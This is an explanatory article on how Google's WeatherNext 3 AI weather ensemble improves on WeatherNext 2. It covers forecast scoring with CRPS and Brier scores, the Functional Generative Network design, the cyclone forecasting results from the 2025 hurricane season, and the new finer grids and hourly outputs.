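# How WeatherNext 3 improves on WeatherNext 2

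## How global forecasts are made and scored

WeatherNext 3 is a global weather model that uses a neural network to produce 64 alternative forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Google DeepMind and Google Research announced it on 3 September 2026 as the successor to WeatherNext 2, which dates from June 2025. According to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), its forecasts are now used in Google Search, the Gemini app and Google Maps. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) describe the design and tests in *WeatherNext 3*, and argue that the new model performs parts of the forecasting process that earlier AI models did not.

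### From measurements to a local forecast

The first of three stages in a conventional forecast is data assimilation, in which a forecasting center turns scattered measurements into a complete picture of the atmosphere at one moment. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organization that supplies national weather services, receives around 800 million observations a day. After quality control, it makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system, as Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues report in *From space to forecast* (2026). Most come from about 90 satellite instruments that measure radiation, from which the center works out temperature and humidity.

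Even 60 million readings leave gaps, so the center starts with a first guess, which is a short forecast made from its previous estimate of the atmosphere. It then adjusts this guess toward the new readings while keeping it consistent with the physical laws of the atmosphere. ECMWF's method, in use since 1997, fits observations spread over time as well as space. The result, called the analysis, is a gridded best estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one moment. It combines measurements with model output and relies more on the model where measurements are few.

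In the second stage, a computer model starts from the analysis and uses the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate the state of the air a few minutes later. It then repeats the calculation from each new result until it reaches day 10 or 15.

The third stage, post-processing, is needed because the output describes conditions over grid cells many kilometers wide, while a thermometer at an airport measures the temperature at one point. For decades forecasters have compared past forecasts for a place with the readings taken there and used the differences to correct the next forecast. A simpler correction adjusts for elevation. If a grid cell has an average elevation of 800 meters, a town inside it lies at 300 meters, and air warms by 6.5 degrees per kilometer of descent, the correction adds 3.25 degrees to the town's forecast.

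### Why AI models learn from analyses

Most AI weather models replace only the middle stage. During training, the network receives one analysis and learns to predict the next, as Lang and Magnusson describe in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. To make a forecast, it uses each prediction as the input for the next.

Analyses suit this kind of training because they have a value at every grid point and height at regular times, which no network of instruments can provide. But centers keep improving their systems, so an everyday analysis from 1995 and one from 2025 differ partly because the methods differ. A reanalysis removes that difference by reprocessing past decades with one consistent system. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis that ECMWF produces for the European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service and that reaches back to 1940. Rasp and colleagues count ERA5 among the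 main reasons for the rapid progress of AI forecasting, but they also name three weaknesses of relying on analyses alone.

ERA5 has biases, particularly in rain and surface temperature. Its rain totals are normally added up from short forecasts that start from the analysis, rather than taken directly from the merged observations, as Lavers explains in *An improved estimate of daily precipitation from the ERA5 reanalysis* (2023). A network trained on those totals therefore learns to imitate a physics-based model's rain, including its errors. In *An evaluation of ERA5 precipitation for climate monitoring* (2022), Lavers, Simmons and colleagues compared ERA5 rain with 24-hour readings from 5,637 stations, covering 2001 to 2020. They found the smallest random errors in winter outside the tropics and the largest in the tropics, and therefore recommended ERA5 rain mostly for regions outside the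 tropics.

Surface temperature poses a different problem because it can change sharply within a few kilometers near a coast, in a valley or on a mountainside, and a coarse grid blurs the change. Google also links the biases in rain and surface temperature to the delay in physics-based data. That explanation does not fit ERA5 well, because ERA5 reconstructs past decades and does not have to be produced quickly, yet its rain is still biased.

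It is better to treat delay as a separate weakness, as the technical paper does. Global analyses describe the atmosphere at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC (universal time), and users wait hours for each one. On the delivery schedule that ECMWF published in May 2026, the 00 UTC analysis arrives at 05:40 and the 06 UTC analysis at 11:40. Anyone who starts a model at 11:30 therefore uses the 00 UTC analysis, which describes conditions eleven and a half hours earlier. Ten minutes later the 06 UTC analysis cuts that gap to less than six hours, and the gap then grows until the next analysis arrives.

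Rasp and colleagues round this delay to a range of 6 to 12 hours. The minimum is about six hours because the analysis includes observations made up to three hours after its nominal time, and then takes about three more hours to produce and publish. A delay of a few hours makes little difference to a forecast of the broad pressure pattern five days ahead, but it means that no available analysis includes a thunderstorm that formed an hour ago.

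The remaining weakness concerns geostationary satellites. These circle the Earth once a day above the equator, which keeps them over one spot and lets them take pictures of the same side of the globe every few minutes. Rasp and colleagues write that analyses use some of these observations only indirectly, which loses information. For example, a center can estimate wind by tracking clouds from one image to the next, then merge that estimate into the analysis instead of the image itself.

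The slides *The use of infrared radiances from geostationary satellites at ECMWF* (Villeneuve, Geer and colleagues, 2026) show that ECMWF merges infrared measurements from five geostationary satellites directly into its analysis. It uses two channels sensitive to water vapor and, since an upgrade in May 2026, a third that carries information about the sea surface. But it uses them only where the sky is clear. A method for cloudy scenes was still in development in March 2026. In trials with one European instrument, that method gave 59% more usable data in one water-vapor channel and more than three times as much in the other. Much of the information the analysis still leaves out is therefore about clouds, which is a drawback for forecasting rain. WeatherNext 3 takes in hourly satellite images, including their cloudy areas, alongside the analysis.

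### ECMWF's forecasts, ensembles and grids

Three ECMWF systems besides ERA5 matter for comparing the two WeatherNext models. One is HRES, the high-resolution physics-based system, whose analysis is the starting point for both models. ECMWF first made HRES identical to one run of its ensemble and now calls the data stream "ENS control". The change took effect with an upgrade on 12 May (ECMWF, 2026). Rasp and colleagues use the older name.

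ENS is ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, for many years the standard against which other probabilistic forecasts were judged. No analysis is exact, and its small errors grow from day to day, so a single forecast doesn't show how far it can be trusted. ECMWF therefore runs 50 forecasts from slightly altered starting states, plus a control forecast from the unaltered one, out to 15 days. Each forecast is called a member. If 15 of 50 members have more than 1 millimeter of rain in Lyon on Thursday afternoon, the forecast chance of that is 30%. The spread, meaning how much the members differ, shows how uncertain the forecast is, and an ensemble with too little spread is overconfident.

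AIFS ENS is ECMWF's own AI ensemble and has been in its second version since May 2026. Like ENS, it has 50 members and a control, which start from the same states as those of ENS, but a neural network steps the forecast forward. The members differ partly because their starting states are altered. As ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* explains, the developers also inject random noise into the network, which learns during training to shape the noise into realistic uncertainty about the coming weather. Both WeatherNext models also make their members from injected noise, using a design called the Functional Generative Network.

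Grid spacing is usually given in degrees. One degree of latitude is about 111 kilometers, so neighboring points are about 28 kilometers apart from north to south on a 0.25° grid, 11 on a 0.1° grid and 5.5 on a 0.05° grid. Google rounds these to 25, 10 and 5. East–west spacing shrinks toward the poles, and at 60° north, roughly the latitude of Oslo, it is half what it is at the equator. ENS has a spacing of about 0.1°, which ECMWF (2025) gives as 9 kilometers. The public AIFS ENS data are on a 0.25° grid.

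Lead time is the time between a forecast's initialization and the moment it describes. Initialization is the nominal time of the atmospheric state the forecast starts from, and the forecast becomes available only later. For WeatherNext 3, Rasp and colleagues assume a latency of seven hours, so a forecast initialized at 00 UTC becomes available at 07 UTC. Its six-hour prediction describes 06 UTC, which has already passed by then. Lead times in their results are measured from initialization unless otherwise stated, so a good score at six hours is less useful in practice than it appears.

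### Scoring a forecast that gives many answers

A single temperature forecast has an obvious error, the difference between forecast and thermometer. An ensemble gives dozens of answers at once, and a fair judgment has to consider both how close they come and whether they differ by the right amount. The main measure in the WeatherNext 3 paper is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For an ensemble of $M$ members with values $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and an observed value $y$, it is

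$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lvert x_i-y\rvert \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lvert x_i-x_j\rvert .$$

The first part of the score is the average distance between the members and the observation. The second is half the average distance between members, over all ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. Lower scores are better, and the score is in the same units as the variable.

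Suppose an ensemble's two members forecast 18 and 22 degrees, and the observed temperature is 21. The members miss by 3 and 1 degrees, an average of 2. The four possible pairs, which include each member paired with itself, differ by 0, 4, 4 and 0 degrees. Their average is also 2, and half of that is 1. The score is 2 minus 1, or 1 degree. A single forecast of 18 has no spread to subtract, so its score is its error, 3 degrees.

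Subtracting the spread favors ensembles that reflect the real uncertainty over those that are too narrow or too wide. Suppose that 18 and 22 degrees are the only possible temperatures and are equally likely. An ensemble with one member at each value scores 1 whichever occurs. Two members at 20 degrees always get a worse score of 2, and members at 10 and 30 degrees score 5. Researchers average the score over many places and dates and then compare models in percent, so a fall from 1.00 to 0.95 degrees counts as a 5% improvement. However, the calculation treats each place and hour separately, so a good average does not guarantee that any one member looks like a plausible weather map.

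A second version, the "fair" CRPS, divides the double sum by $2M(M-1)$ instead of $2M^2$. It estimates how an ensemble of unlimited size would score. In the example above it gives 0, a perfect score, even though both members missed. Rasp and colleagues use the ordinary version for evaluation, partly because it reflects the forecasts that users receive and partly because the fair version assumes independent members, while WeatherNext 3 draws its members from more than one separately trained network. They use the fair version only for ENS at 0.1°, for which they had downloaded only 48 members. With 48 members, the fair version subtracts about 2% more spread than the ordinary one, which if anything favors ENS.

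The paper uses the Brier score for events that either happen or don't, such as more than 1 millimeter of rain in six hours. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over many forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are again better, but a low score can be misleading for rare events. If heavy rain falls 1% of the time, a forecast that always gives it a 0% chance scores 0.01, even though it never warns of heavy rain.

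CRPS is the Brier score for "no warmer than this temperature", added up across all possible temperatures. In the example with members at 18 and 22, the ensemble gives a probability of one half at every threshold between them. The Brier score is therefore 0.25 across those 4 degrees, which adds up to a CRPS of 1 degree, as before.

A model is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities imply. If it gives a 30% chance of rain on 200 occasions, it should rain on about 60 of them. An overconfident model might give a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains only 70% of the time. Researchers check calibration with a reliability diagram, which plots the forecast probability against the observed frequency. The points of a well-calibrated forecast lie on the diagonal.

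A perfectly calibrated forecast can still give little information. In a town where rain falls on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance every day is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster identifies the third of days with an 80% chance of rain and predicts 5% for the rest. If those probabilities are right, this forecaster is also calibrated but has a better score of 0.085.

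## How WeatherNext 2 works

In June 2025, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Functional Generative Network (FGN), the design behind WeatherNext 2, and compared it with GenCast, Google DeepMind's previous ensemble model. Google then ran a variant called WeatherNext Cyclones live through most of a hurricane season before launching WeatherNext 2 publicly on 17 November 2025. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the variant. Google's launch announcement, *WeatherNext 2* (2025), said that outside users could now get the forecasts through its data services and that Search, Gemini and Pixel Weather already used them.

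### One six-hour step

The network receives two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, such as those at 00 and 06 UTC, and predicts the state six hours later, at 12 UTC. Each state covers the globe on a 0.25° grid of about a million points. At every point, it includes temperature, humidity, three wind components and geopotential, which gives the height of the pressure level, at 13 pressure levels from near the ground to about 20 kilometers up. It also includes air temperature at 2 meters, two wind components at 10 meters, sea-level pressure and sea surface temperature. In addition to the two states, the network receives the terrain height, a map of land and sea, the time of day and the time of year.

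WeatherNext 2 predicts rain but does not take it as an input. HRES analyses describe the first moment of a forecast, before any rain has accumulated, so they contain no rain totals. Alet and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict ERA5's six-hour rain totals, including their biases. With rain included, each predicted state has 84 values per grid point, or 87 million in all. The operational version also predicts winds at 100 meters, as Google's list of renamed variables shows.

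The design is called encode-process-decode, after the three parts of its calculation. An encoder first moves information from the grid to the processor mesh, a coarser set of points on which the network does most of its computation. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. Six rounds of splitting every triangle into four give 40,962 points about 120 kilometers apart, or one for every 25 grid points. Unlike the points of a latitude–longitude grid, they do not crowd together near the poles. For each mesh point, the encoder turns information from the surrounding grid points into 768 numbers, whose meaning the network learns during training.

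The processor then updates these numbers in 24 layers. In each layer, mesh points exchange information with nearby points, so that a pressure trough can influence the weather downstream of it. A decoder converts the result back to the 0.25° grid as the predicted state at 12 UTC. For the next step, the network takes the states at 06 and 12 UTC as input and predicts the state at 18 UTC. A 15-day forecast takes 60 such steps.

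The main network produced forecasts only at six-hour intervals. Rasp and colleagues explain that WeatherNext 2 filled in the hours between with a separate network that had the same architecture but its own learned weights. In a 15-day forecast, the main network therefore supplied 60 of the 360 hourly states, and the second network supplied the other 300. The June 2025 paper covers only the six-hour steps. Google advertised forecasts "up to 1-hour" at the November launch.

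### Where the ensemble's variety comes from

Given the same two states, an ordinary network always returns the same forecast. To get different ones, FGN draws 32 random numbers for each member at every step and feeds them into the network's normalization layers. A normalization layer brings the 768 numbers at a mesh point to a standard range, then multiplies each by a factor and adds an offset. In FGN the factors and offsets depend on the random draw, so every draw gives a slightly different network. Alet and colleagues write this as

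$$\theta = \theta^{*} + \Delta\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\theta^{*}$ stands for the average weights of the network, $\epsilon$ for the random draw, and $\Delta$ for a learned matrix that determines how the draw changes the weights.

The same factors and offsets apply everywhere on the globe, which keeps a forecast coherent. Suppose one draw makes the network respond slightly more strongly to warm, moist air. In a storm over Spain, that change would alter pressure, wind and rain together, across the whole storm. Separate noise at each grid point would have changed neighboring points in unrelated ways. ECMWF's AI ensemble, as described in 2024, also fed noise through normalization layers, but used different noise at different locations.

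Noise covers the uncertainty that remains because two gridded states never describe the atmosphere completely. A further uncertainty concerns the network itself, since a limited number of past decades does not determine its weights uniquely. The developers therefore trained four networks from different random starting weights. Each produces a quarter of the ensemble, and a member stays with one network for all 60 steps. Where the four disagree, the training data did not settle the answer. The operational ensemble has 64 members, 16 from each network. (WeatherNext 3 uses two larger networks and adds a technique called epistemic dropout.)

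A bad network can spoil its share of the ensemble members. During validation on 2022 weather, one of the four networks produced several unstable forecasts. The developers noticed the instability in the averaged statistics of the forecast maps, discarded the network and trained a replacement.

### Training on two samples at a time

In training, the network makes two forecasts from the same input with different noise, and the developers score them with the fair CRPS. For two samples $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a true value $y$, it is

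$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\lvert x_1-y\rvert+\lvert x_2-y\rvert\bigr)-\tfrac{1}{2}\lvert x_1-x_2\rvert .$$

The score is zero if the true value lies between the two samples. Otherwise, it is the distance from the true value to the nearer sample. Samples that scatter too widely score worse on average because both often land far from the truth on the same side. Samples score best on average when they vary as much as the weather does.

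Training on the ordinary CRPS would produce badly overconfident forecasts, because with only two samples it subtracts half as much spread. If the real uncertainty follows a bell curve, an ensemble centered on the right value gets its best score with only 38% of the right spread.

The loss is a weighted average of fair scores, each computed for a single variable, height and location, so it does not directly reward a map that is plausible as a whole. For example, two neighboring towns might always get rain together or stay dry together, with equal chances. One two-member ensemble has rain in both towns in one member and in neither town in the other. A second ensemble has rain only in the first town in one member and only in the second town in the other. Both ensembles give each town a 50% chance of rain and get the same score, even though every member of the second has rain in exactly one town,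 which never happens.

FGN mostly avoids this fault. All the variation in its 87 million output values comes from a noise vector of 32 numbers, which acts on every location through the same weights. Alet and colleagues speculate that this constraint helps because the easiest way for the network to score well everywhere is then to learn how places and variables depend on one another. A larger noise vector might loosen the constraint, which they suggest could remove the faint honeycomb patterns in some forecast maps.

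Training moved from coarse to fine resolution. Each network was first trained on ERA5 data from 1979 onward, with 400,000 updates at 1° and 12-hour steps, then 100,000 with six-hour steps, and then 32,000 at 0.25°. A last stage of 18,000 updates used HRES analyses from 2016 onward, because the model starts from these in live use. In this stage the network also learned to run on its own output for up to eight six-hour steps (two days), with the loss averaged over all steps. Without training on its own output, a few forecasts became physically impossible late in the 15 days. Training one network took about three days and 490 chip-days on Google's TPU processors.

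### Results against GenCast in 2025

GenCast was the first AI model to clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ENS, which made it a demanding comparison. It is a diffusion model, so at each forecast step it starts with random noise and passes it through its network repeatedly to refine it into a weather map. FGN needs only one pass per step. It makes a 15-day forecast in just under a minute on one TPU, eight times faster than GenCast, even though it is a larger model and takes twice as many steps. A full 64-member ensemble requires 3,840 passes, one for each member at each step, although Google writes on its developer pages that WeatherNext 2 generates all 64 members "in a single forward pass". The members can run in parallel.

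To test accuracy, Alet and colleagues trained FGN on data through 2022 and forecast the weather of 2023. Both models had 56 members and started from HRES analyses. FGN had the lower CRPS for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by 6.5% on average and 18% at most. Google puts the improvement at "around 10-20%" on its developer pages, well above the paper's average. The FGN ensemble's spread also closely matched its errors at all lead times.

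The paper then tests for the two-towns problem by scoring averages and maxima over areas from 120 to 3,828 kilometers wide. An ensemble with the wrong relations between places would do worse on these than on single points. FGN beat GenCast by 8.7% on averages and 7.5% on maxima, slightly more than at single points.

Part of FGN's 6.5% gain over GenCast came from a bigger system. A reduced FGN, with one network of GenCast's size, GenCast's 12-hour steps and no training on its own output, beat GenCast by 2.7% on average. Training on its own output raised this to 4%. The rest came from larger networks, using four of them instead of one, and shorter steps.

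These results measure agreement with ECMWF's analysis, which supplied both the training data and the starting states, so they do not show how well the forecasts matched readings from thermometers or rain gauges. The developers left rain out of their main results because they did not trust the data they had for checking rain forecasts.

### Predicting cyclones directly

The operational WeatherNext 2 is a close variant of WeatherNext Cyclones, and Google asks users of the open version to cite the *Nature* paper. Adding cyclones to the training hardly affects the rest of the forecast. Alet and colleagues report in the paper's supplement that the cyclone model and the June 2025 design have nearly identical skill on ordinary weather variables. The supplement also compares the cyclone model with ENS, which the 2025 paper does not do. On the weather of 2023, the cyclone model's CRPS was 10.8% lower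 on average.

Forecasters usually find cyclones in a model's output by running a tracking program over the predicted pressure and wind. This works well enough for a storm's position but fails for its intensity (the maximum sustained wind), because the strongest winds blow in a ring too narrow for a 0.25° grid to resolve. A model trained only on such grids therefore predicts storms that are too weak.

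WeatherNext Cyclones also learns from IBTrACS, an archive in which experts have recorded the position, strength and size of nearly 5,000 storms. Since the network produces maps, Alet and colleagues turned the archive into two kinds of map. The first shows where cyclones are, with a value of 1 at a storm's center that falls smoothly to 0.61 at 120 kilometers and 0.14 at 240. The second shows a property such as maximum wind, and has the storm's recorded value at every grid point within 120 kilometers of the center. These property maps are blank everywhere else, and the network receives no training signal from them there.

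In a live forecast, the network predicts both kinds of map along with the weather, and a tracking program converts them back into a list of storms. The program can place a storm's center between grid points, which makes positions more accurate in the first days of the forecast. The network does not use the cyclone maps as input for the next step, so the later forecast of a storm depends only on the predicted atmosphere.

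In separate tests, reading storms from the learned maps instead of from pressure and wind consistently improved intensity forecasts. Training on the archive also improved the underlying weather forecast enough to reduce track errors, but only slightly and only after about five days.

For storms in 2023 and 2024, the ensemble's average position was off by 230 kilometers after five days, compared with 370 for ENS and 335 for GenCast. The ensemble's three-day intensity error was 3.75 knots (7 km/h) smaller than that of HAFS, a high-resolution US hurricane model. Part of that margin may come from averaging, since the mean of 50 forecasts tends to have smaller errors than HAFS's single forecast. According to the supplement, averaging does give the ensemble an advantage, but forecasters use ensemble means in the same way.

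### The 2025 hurricane season

Google began publishing live forecasts from WeatherNext Cyclones on 12 June 2025. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) also received them, and its forecasters began using AI models as guidance during the season, according to the National Weather Service. The NHC issues its own forecast three hours after the nominal starting time, but Google's is available only after about six and a half hours. Forecasters therefore use Google's previous run, shifted to match the storm's latest observed position. The NHC calls this adjusted ensemble mean GDMI.

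After each season, the center compares all forecasts with its final reconstruction of each storm's path. The table gives average track errors from the 2025 edition of the *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), converted from nautical miles to kilometers.

| Lead time | Atlantic, official forecast | Atlantic, GDMI | Eastern Pacific, official forecast | Eastern Pacific, GDMI |
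|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 58 | 49 | 51 | 51 |
| 2 days | 91 | 77 | 76 | 72 |
| 3 days | 151 | 123 | 97 | 84 |
| 4 days | 211 | 207 | 144 | 105 |
| 5 days | 312 | 321 | 207 | 162 |

In the Atlantic, GDMI's three-day error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's, and the official forecast was more accurate only at five days. In the eastern Pacific, GDMI's error was 27% smaller at four days, its largest lead, and 22% smaller at five days. No other single model was nearly as accurate overall. GFS, the main US global model, had a three-day error of 238 kilometers in the Atlantic, almost twice GDMI's.

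GDMI's intensity forecasts were weaker. In the Atlantic, they were slightly better than the official forecast from 36 to 60 hours and worse at 12 hours and at five days. In the eastern Pacific, they were worse than the official forecast at every lead time, and worse than at least one regional hurricane model from 60 hours onward. At five days, GDMI's error there was 16.7 knots, compared with 12.0 for HAFS. The live forecasts therefore did not fully match the better intensity results for 2023 and 2024. One reason may be that Google did not replace the tracking program until 25 September, after much of the season had passed. According to the supplement, the new version noticeably improved intensity forecasts and greatly improved the predicted extent of strong winds.

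The samples are small. At five days, the table uses 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them successive forecasts of the same storm. It also omits the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because GDMI was not yet available. The forecasters could see GDMI while they wrote the official forecast, so that forecast is not a purely human benchmark. The center applies the same rules to every model, but Cangialosi and Martinez are also co-authors of the *Nature* paper.

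Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October as a Category 5 storm, was the season's best-known case. Steering winds were weak, and the models' forecasts of its path differed widely. In a slide presentation on the season, NOAA, the hurricane center's parent agency, ranks GDMI as the best model for Melissa's track and rates it as comparable to the official forecast or slightly better. Google DeepMind (2026) says the model also predicted the storm's rapid strengthening and helped the center warn early.

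Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that GDMI still led all other publicly available models in track forecasting across the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific, based on preliminary figures up to 6 September 2026. Nearly all of those forecasts were made before WeatherNext 3 was announced.

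## Finer grids and hourly steps

Google's announcement of WeatherNext 3 called its global weather picture "roughly five times sharper" than that of WeatherNext 2, while Google's developer pages use the more cautious "up to" five times. The number compares the distance between neighboring grid points. Among the variables that both models predict, it applies only to air temperature at 2 meters, which went from points 0.25° apart to points 0.05° apart (about 5 kilometers). WeatherNext 3 also gives dewpoint, the temperature at which water vapor in cooling air starts to condense, at 0.05°, but WeatherNext 2 did not predict it. The other surface variables went from 0.25° to 0.1°, which is 2.5 times finer. Temperature, wind and humidity higher in the atmosphere stayed at 0.25°.

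### Resolution by variable

The table combines the data list in Rasp and colleagues' paper with Google's published specifications. WeatherNext 2's hourly values came from its second network.

| Variable | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherNext 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 2 meters | 0.25°, hourly | 0.05° and 0.1°, hourly |
| Dewpoint at 2 meters | none | 0.05° and 0.1°, hourly |
| Wind at 10 and 100 meters | 0.25°, hourly | 0.1°, hourly |
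| Sea-level pressure, sea surface temperature | 0.25°, hourly | 0.1°, hourly |
| Precipitation | 0.25°, six-hour totals | 0.1°, hourly totals |
| Cloud cover, solar radiation | none | 0.1°, hourly |
| Six fields on pressure levels | 0.25°, hourly | 0.25°, hourly |
| The other 72 fields on pressure levels | 0.25°, every six hours | 0.25°, every six hours |

WeatherNext 3 forecasts wind at 10 meters and at 100 meters, where wind turbines operate, on the 0.1° grid. It forecasts winds higher up at 25 kilometers. Google's announcement gives wind speed as its example of a 25-kilometer variable, and 9to5Google's summary lists it the same way, but this is correct only for the higher winds.

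A global 0.25° grid has 721 rows of 1,440 points, or 1.04 million in all. A 0.1° grid has 1,801 rows of 3,600, or 6.48 million, and a 0.05° grid has about 26 million. The new temperature map therefore has 25 times as many points as the old one, with one-fifth the distance between them.

Finer grids and hourly steps greatly increase the output. For each six hours of a single ensemble member, the published fields of WeatherNext 3 contain just over a billion values: about 660 million at 0.1°, 310 million at 0.05° and 80 million on pressure levels. The main network of WeatherNext 2 produced about 90 million. Moving the pressure-level fields to 0.1° would have added about 425 million values, which is a likely reason they were left at 0.25°. ENS still has a finer grid on pressure levels, since it calculates the whole atmosphere at about 0.1° spacing.

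Google also distributes the forecasts differently. It released all 64 members of WeatherNext 2 through BigQuery and Earth Engine, two of its services for querying large datasets. For WeatherNext 3, Google's *WeatherNext forecasts on BigQuery* lists only the ensemble mean and five percentiles of each variable. Percentiles show how uncertain tomorrow's wind is at one wind farm, but not whether the members with strong wind there also have strong wind at a neighboring farm. Users who need to know that must download the members from Google's cloud storage.

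### Grid spacing and real detail

Grid spacing limits how small the features in a forecast can be. A wave needs at least two grid points, one for the crest and one for the trough, so the shortest wave is about 56 kilometers long on a 0.25° grid, 22 kilometers on a 0.1° grid and 11 kilometers on a 0.05° grid. The smallest features a model predicts well are usually larger than these limits.

Extra grid points do not always carry extra information. Interpolating a coarse map to a finer grid adds no knowledge of the weather between the original points. Alet and colleagues note that even the usual 0.25° version of ERA5 is slightly finer than the original, which has a spacing of about 0.28°. WeatherNext 3 needed a finer source for its 0.1° grid, so its developers trained it on HRES data from 2016 onward.

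Terrain data can also make a map look detailed with little effort. The standard elevation correction uses a map of the ground to add every valley and ridge to a coarse temperature map. The added detail may well improve the forecast, but only a comparison with thermometer readings can show whether it does.

The method of calculation also matters. Physics-based models usually need several grid spacings to handle a feature properly, because their numerical methods weaken the shortest waves. A neural network that gives a single answer and learns to minimize its average squared error produces blurred maps for a different reason. If a shower is equally likely to hit either of two neighboring valleys, the network will predict half the rain in each. An ensemble can avoid this by putting the whole shower in one valley in some members and in the other valley in the rest.

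Alet and colleagues used power spectra, which measure how much a map varies at each wavelength, to check the design behind WeatherNext 2 for blurring. Blurred forecasts have too little variation at short wavelengths. At 0.25°, the spectra of the forecasts generally matched those of the analysis, even on day 15. Some smooth fields, such as geopotential in the middle of the atmosphere, had slightly too much variation at wavelengths of around 100 kilometers, close to the spacing of the processor mesh. But a power spectrum contains no information about position, so a forecast that moved every shower 50 kilometers east would have nearly the same spectrum, even though it would be wrong in many towns.

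Predictability also limits what a finer grid can add. No model can predict a week ahead which valley a shower will hit, so the members of a good ensemble will put showers in many different places, and a map of rain probabilities will look smooth even at 0.1°.

Models can also predict the effects of features that are too small for their grids, such as the ring of strongest wind in a hurricane. Google DeepMind says WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts intensity well with data points 28 kilometers apart, although forecasters had regarded very high resolution as the main requirement for doing so. It says a smaller version, WeatherNext 2-mini, also performs very well with points 111 kilometers apart. Both results are plausible because the models were trained on the storm archive.

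### Two grids and a shared mesh

WeatherNext 2 read and wrote all its data on one grid. WeatherNext 3 uses a coarse 0.25° grid for all gridded variables and a fine 0.1° grid for surface variables, satellite images and rain estimates. The network predicts surface variables separately on each grid. For example, it predicts the 2-meter temperature over Lyon once at 0.25° and once at 0.1°. Google publishes the 0.1° version.

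One step of the calculation runs as follows, according to Rasp and colleagues:

1. At every point of each grid, the network turns the input values into 1,024 numbers.
2. Each grid has its own encoder, which gathers these numbers from the surrounding grid points onto the processor mesh. The encoder also keeps an updated set of numbers at each grid point.
3. At every mesh point, the network adds the contributions from the two grids together. The processor then works on the sum.
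4. Each grid has its own decoder, which carries the result from the mesh back to the grid points and adds it to the numbers kept there in the second step.
5. A small network turns the total at each grid point into temperature, wind and the other forecast variables.

The numbers that stay on the grid in the second step and return in the fourth form a skip connection, a path that bypasses the mesh. Because data from the two grids is combined only on the mesh, the developers did not have to interpolate all of it to one spacing. They could add a fine grid for the surface without the extra computation of using one at 13 pressure levels.

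The mesh is as coarse as before, with 40,962 points, or one for every 12,450 square kilometers. Each mesh point serves about 25 points of the coarse grid and 158 of the fine one. The fine grid takes in 12 surface variables from each of two analysis states, or about 3,800 values per mesh point before counting satellite images. Each mesh point has to summarize all of this, along with everything from the coarse grid, in only 1,024 numbers. Those numbers can record that the western half of its area is cloudier than the eastern half, but they can't hold a complete map of the clouds.

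Much of the fine detail must therefore come from the grid. The skip connection supplies the detail in the starting state, along with terrain height and a land-sea map at 0.1°. The network also predicts most variables as a change from the last input state. Suppose a valley is 4 degrees colder than the ridge above it at 06 UTC, and the network predicts 3 degrees of warming at both places by noon. The valley is still 4 degrees colder at noon, even though the mesh never represented it separately. If valleys usually warm faster than ridges, the network can learn that too, because its inputs include the terrain height at both points.

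Fine detail is harder to predict when it moves. A narrow band of rain may travel 200 kilometers in six hours, and information about it has to pass from one part of the grid to another mainly through the mesh. The fine grid should therefore probably help most with detail tied to the ground, such as temperature in mountains or near a coast, and less with showers and fronts.

Google's announcement says the forecasts keep "physical consistency" from global wind patterns down to local topography. The two grids share a mesh and random noise, which encourages this consistency. But the training loss scores the grids separately and has no term that compares them, so the 0.25° and 0.1° versions of a variable are not guaranteed to agree exactly.

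The station head calculates the 0.05° values from the fine grid's internal numbers and the local elevation, so they do not come from a third grid of the same kind. It could calculate values for any point on Earth, and Google chose the 0.05° spacing for publishing the results.

### Six hourly forecasts from one step

Like WeatherNext 2, WeatherNext 3 moves forward six hours at a time. For example, it predicts the state at 18 UTC from the states at 06 and 12 UTC. But in the same calculation, it predicts the surface weather at each hour from 13 to 17 UTC. The network has a separate output channel for each hour, so it treats the temperature at 13 UTC and the temperature at 14 UTC as two different variables. A 15-day forecast still takes 60 steps but gives the surface weather at 360 hourly intervals.

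To make the next step, the network takes as input the analysis variables at 12 and 18 UTC, but not the hours between. A model with one-hour steps would have to run 360 times, each time on its own previous output, which would take longer and give errors more chances to build up.

Hourly predictions require training data for every hour. ERA5 provides this, but HRES analyses are available only every six hours, so the developers fill the gaps with HRES forecasts one to five hours ahead. For surface wind at 15 UTC, for example, WeatherNext 3 is trained partly on three-hour forecasts from HRES, a physics-based model, started at 12 UTC.

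The full forecast files reflect this design. According to Google's guide, each value has a six-hourly lead time and an offset of up to five hours within that step, and users have to combine the two to get an hourly series. The files with ensemble means and percentiles are already in hourly order.

WeatherNext 2 could already produce hourly forecasts, as Dataconomy's *Google's WeatherNext 2 pushes global forecasting to one hour resolution* (2025) reported. But Google's standard dataset for WeatherNext 2 left out the second network's hourly values, which were available to customers who ran the model themselves on Google's cloud platform. This explains why Google could promise hourly forecasts in 2025 and still write in 2026 that WeatherNext 2 had worked in six-hour increments.

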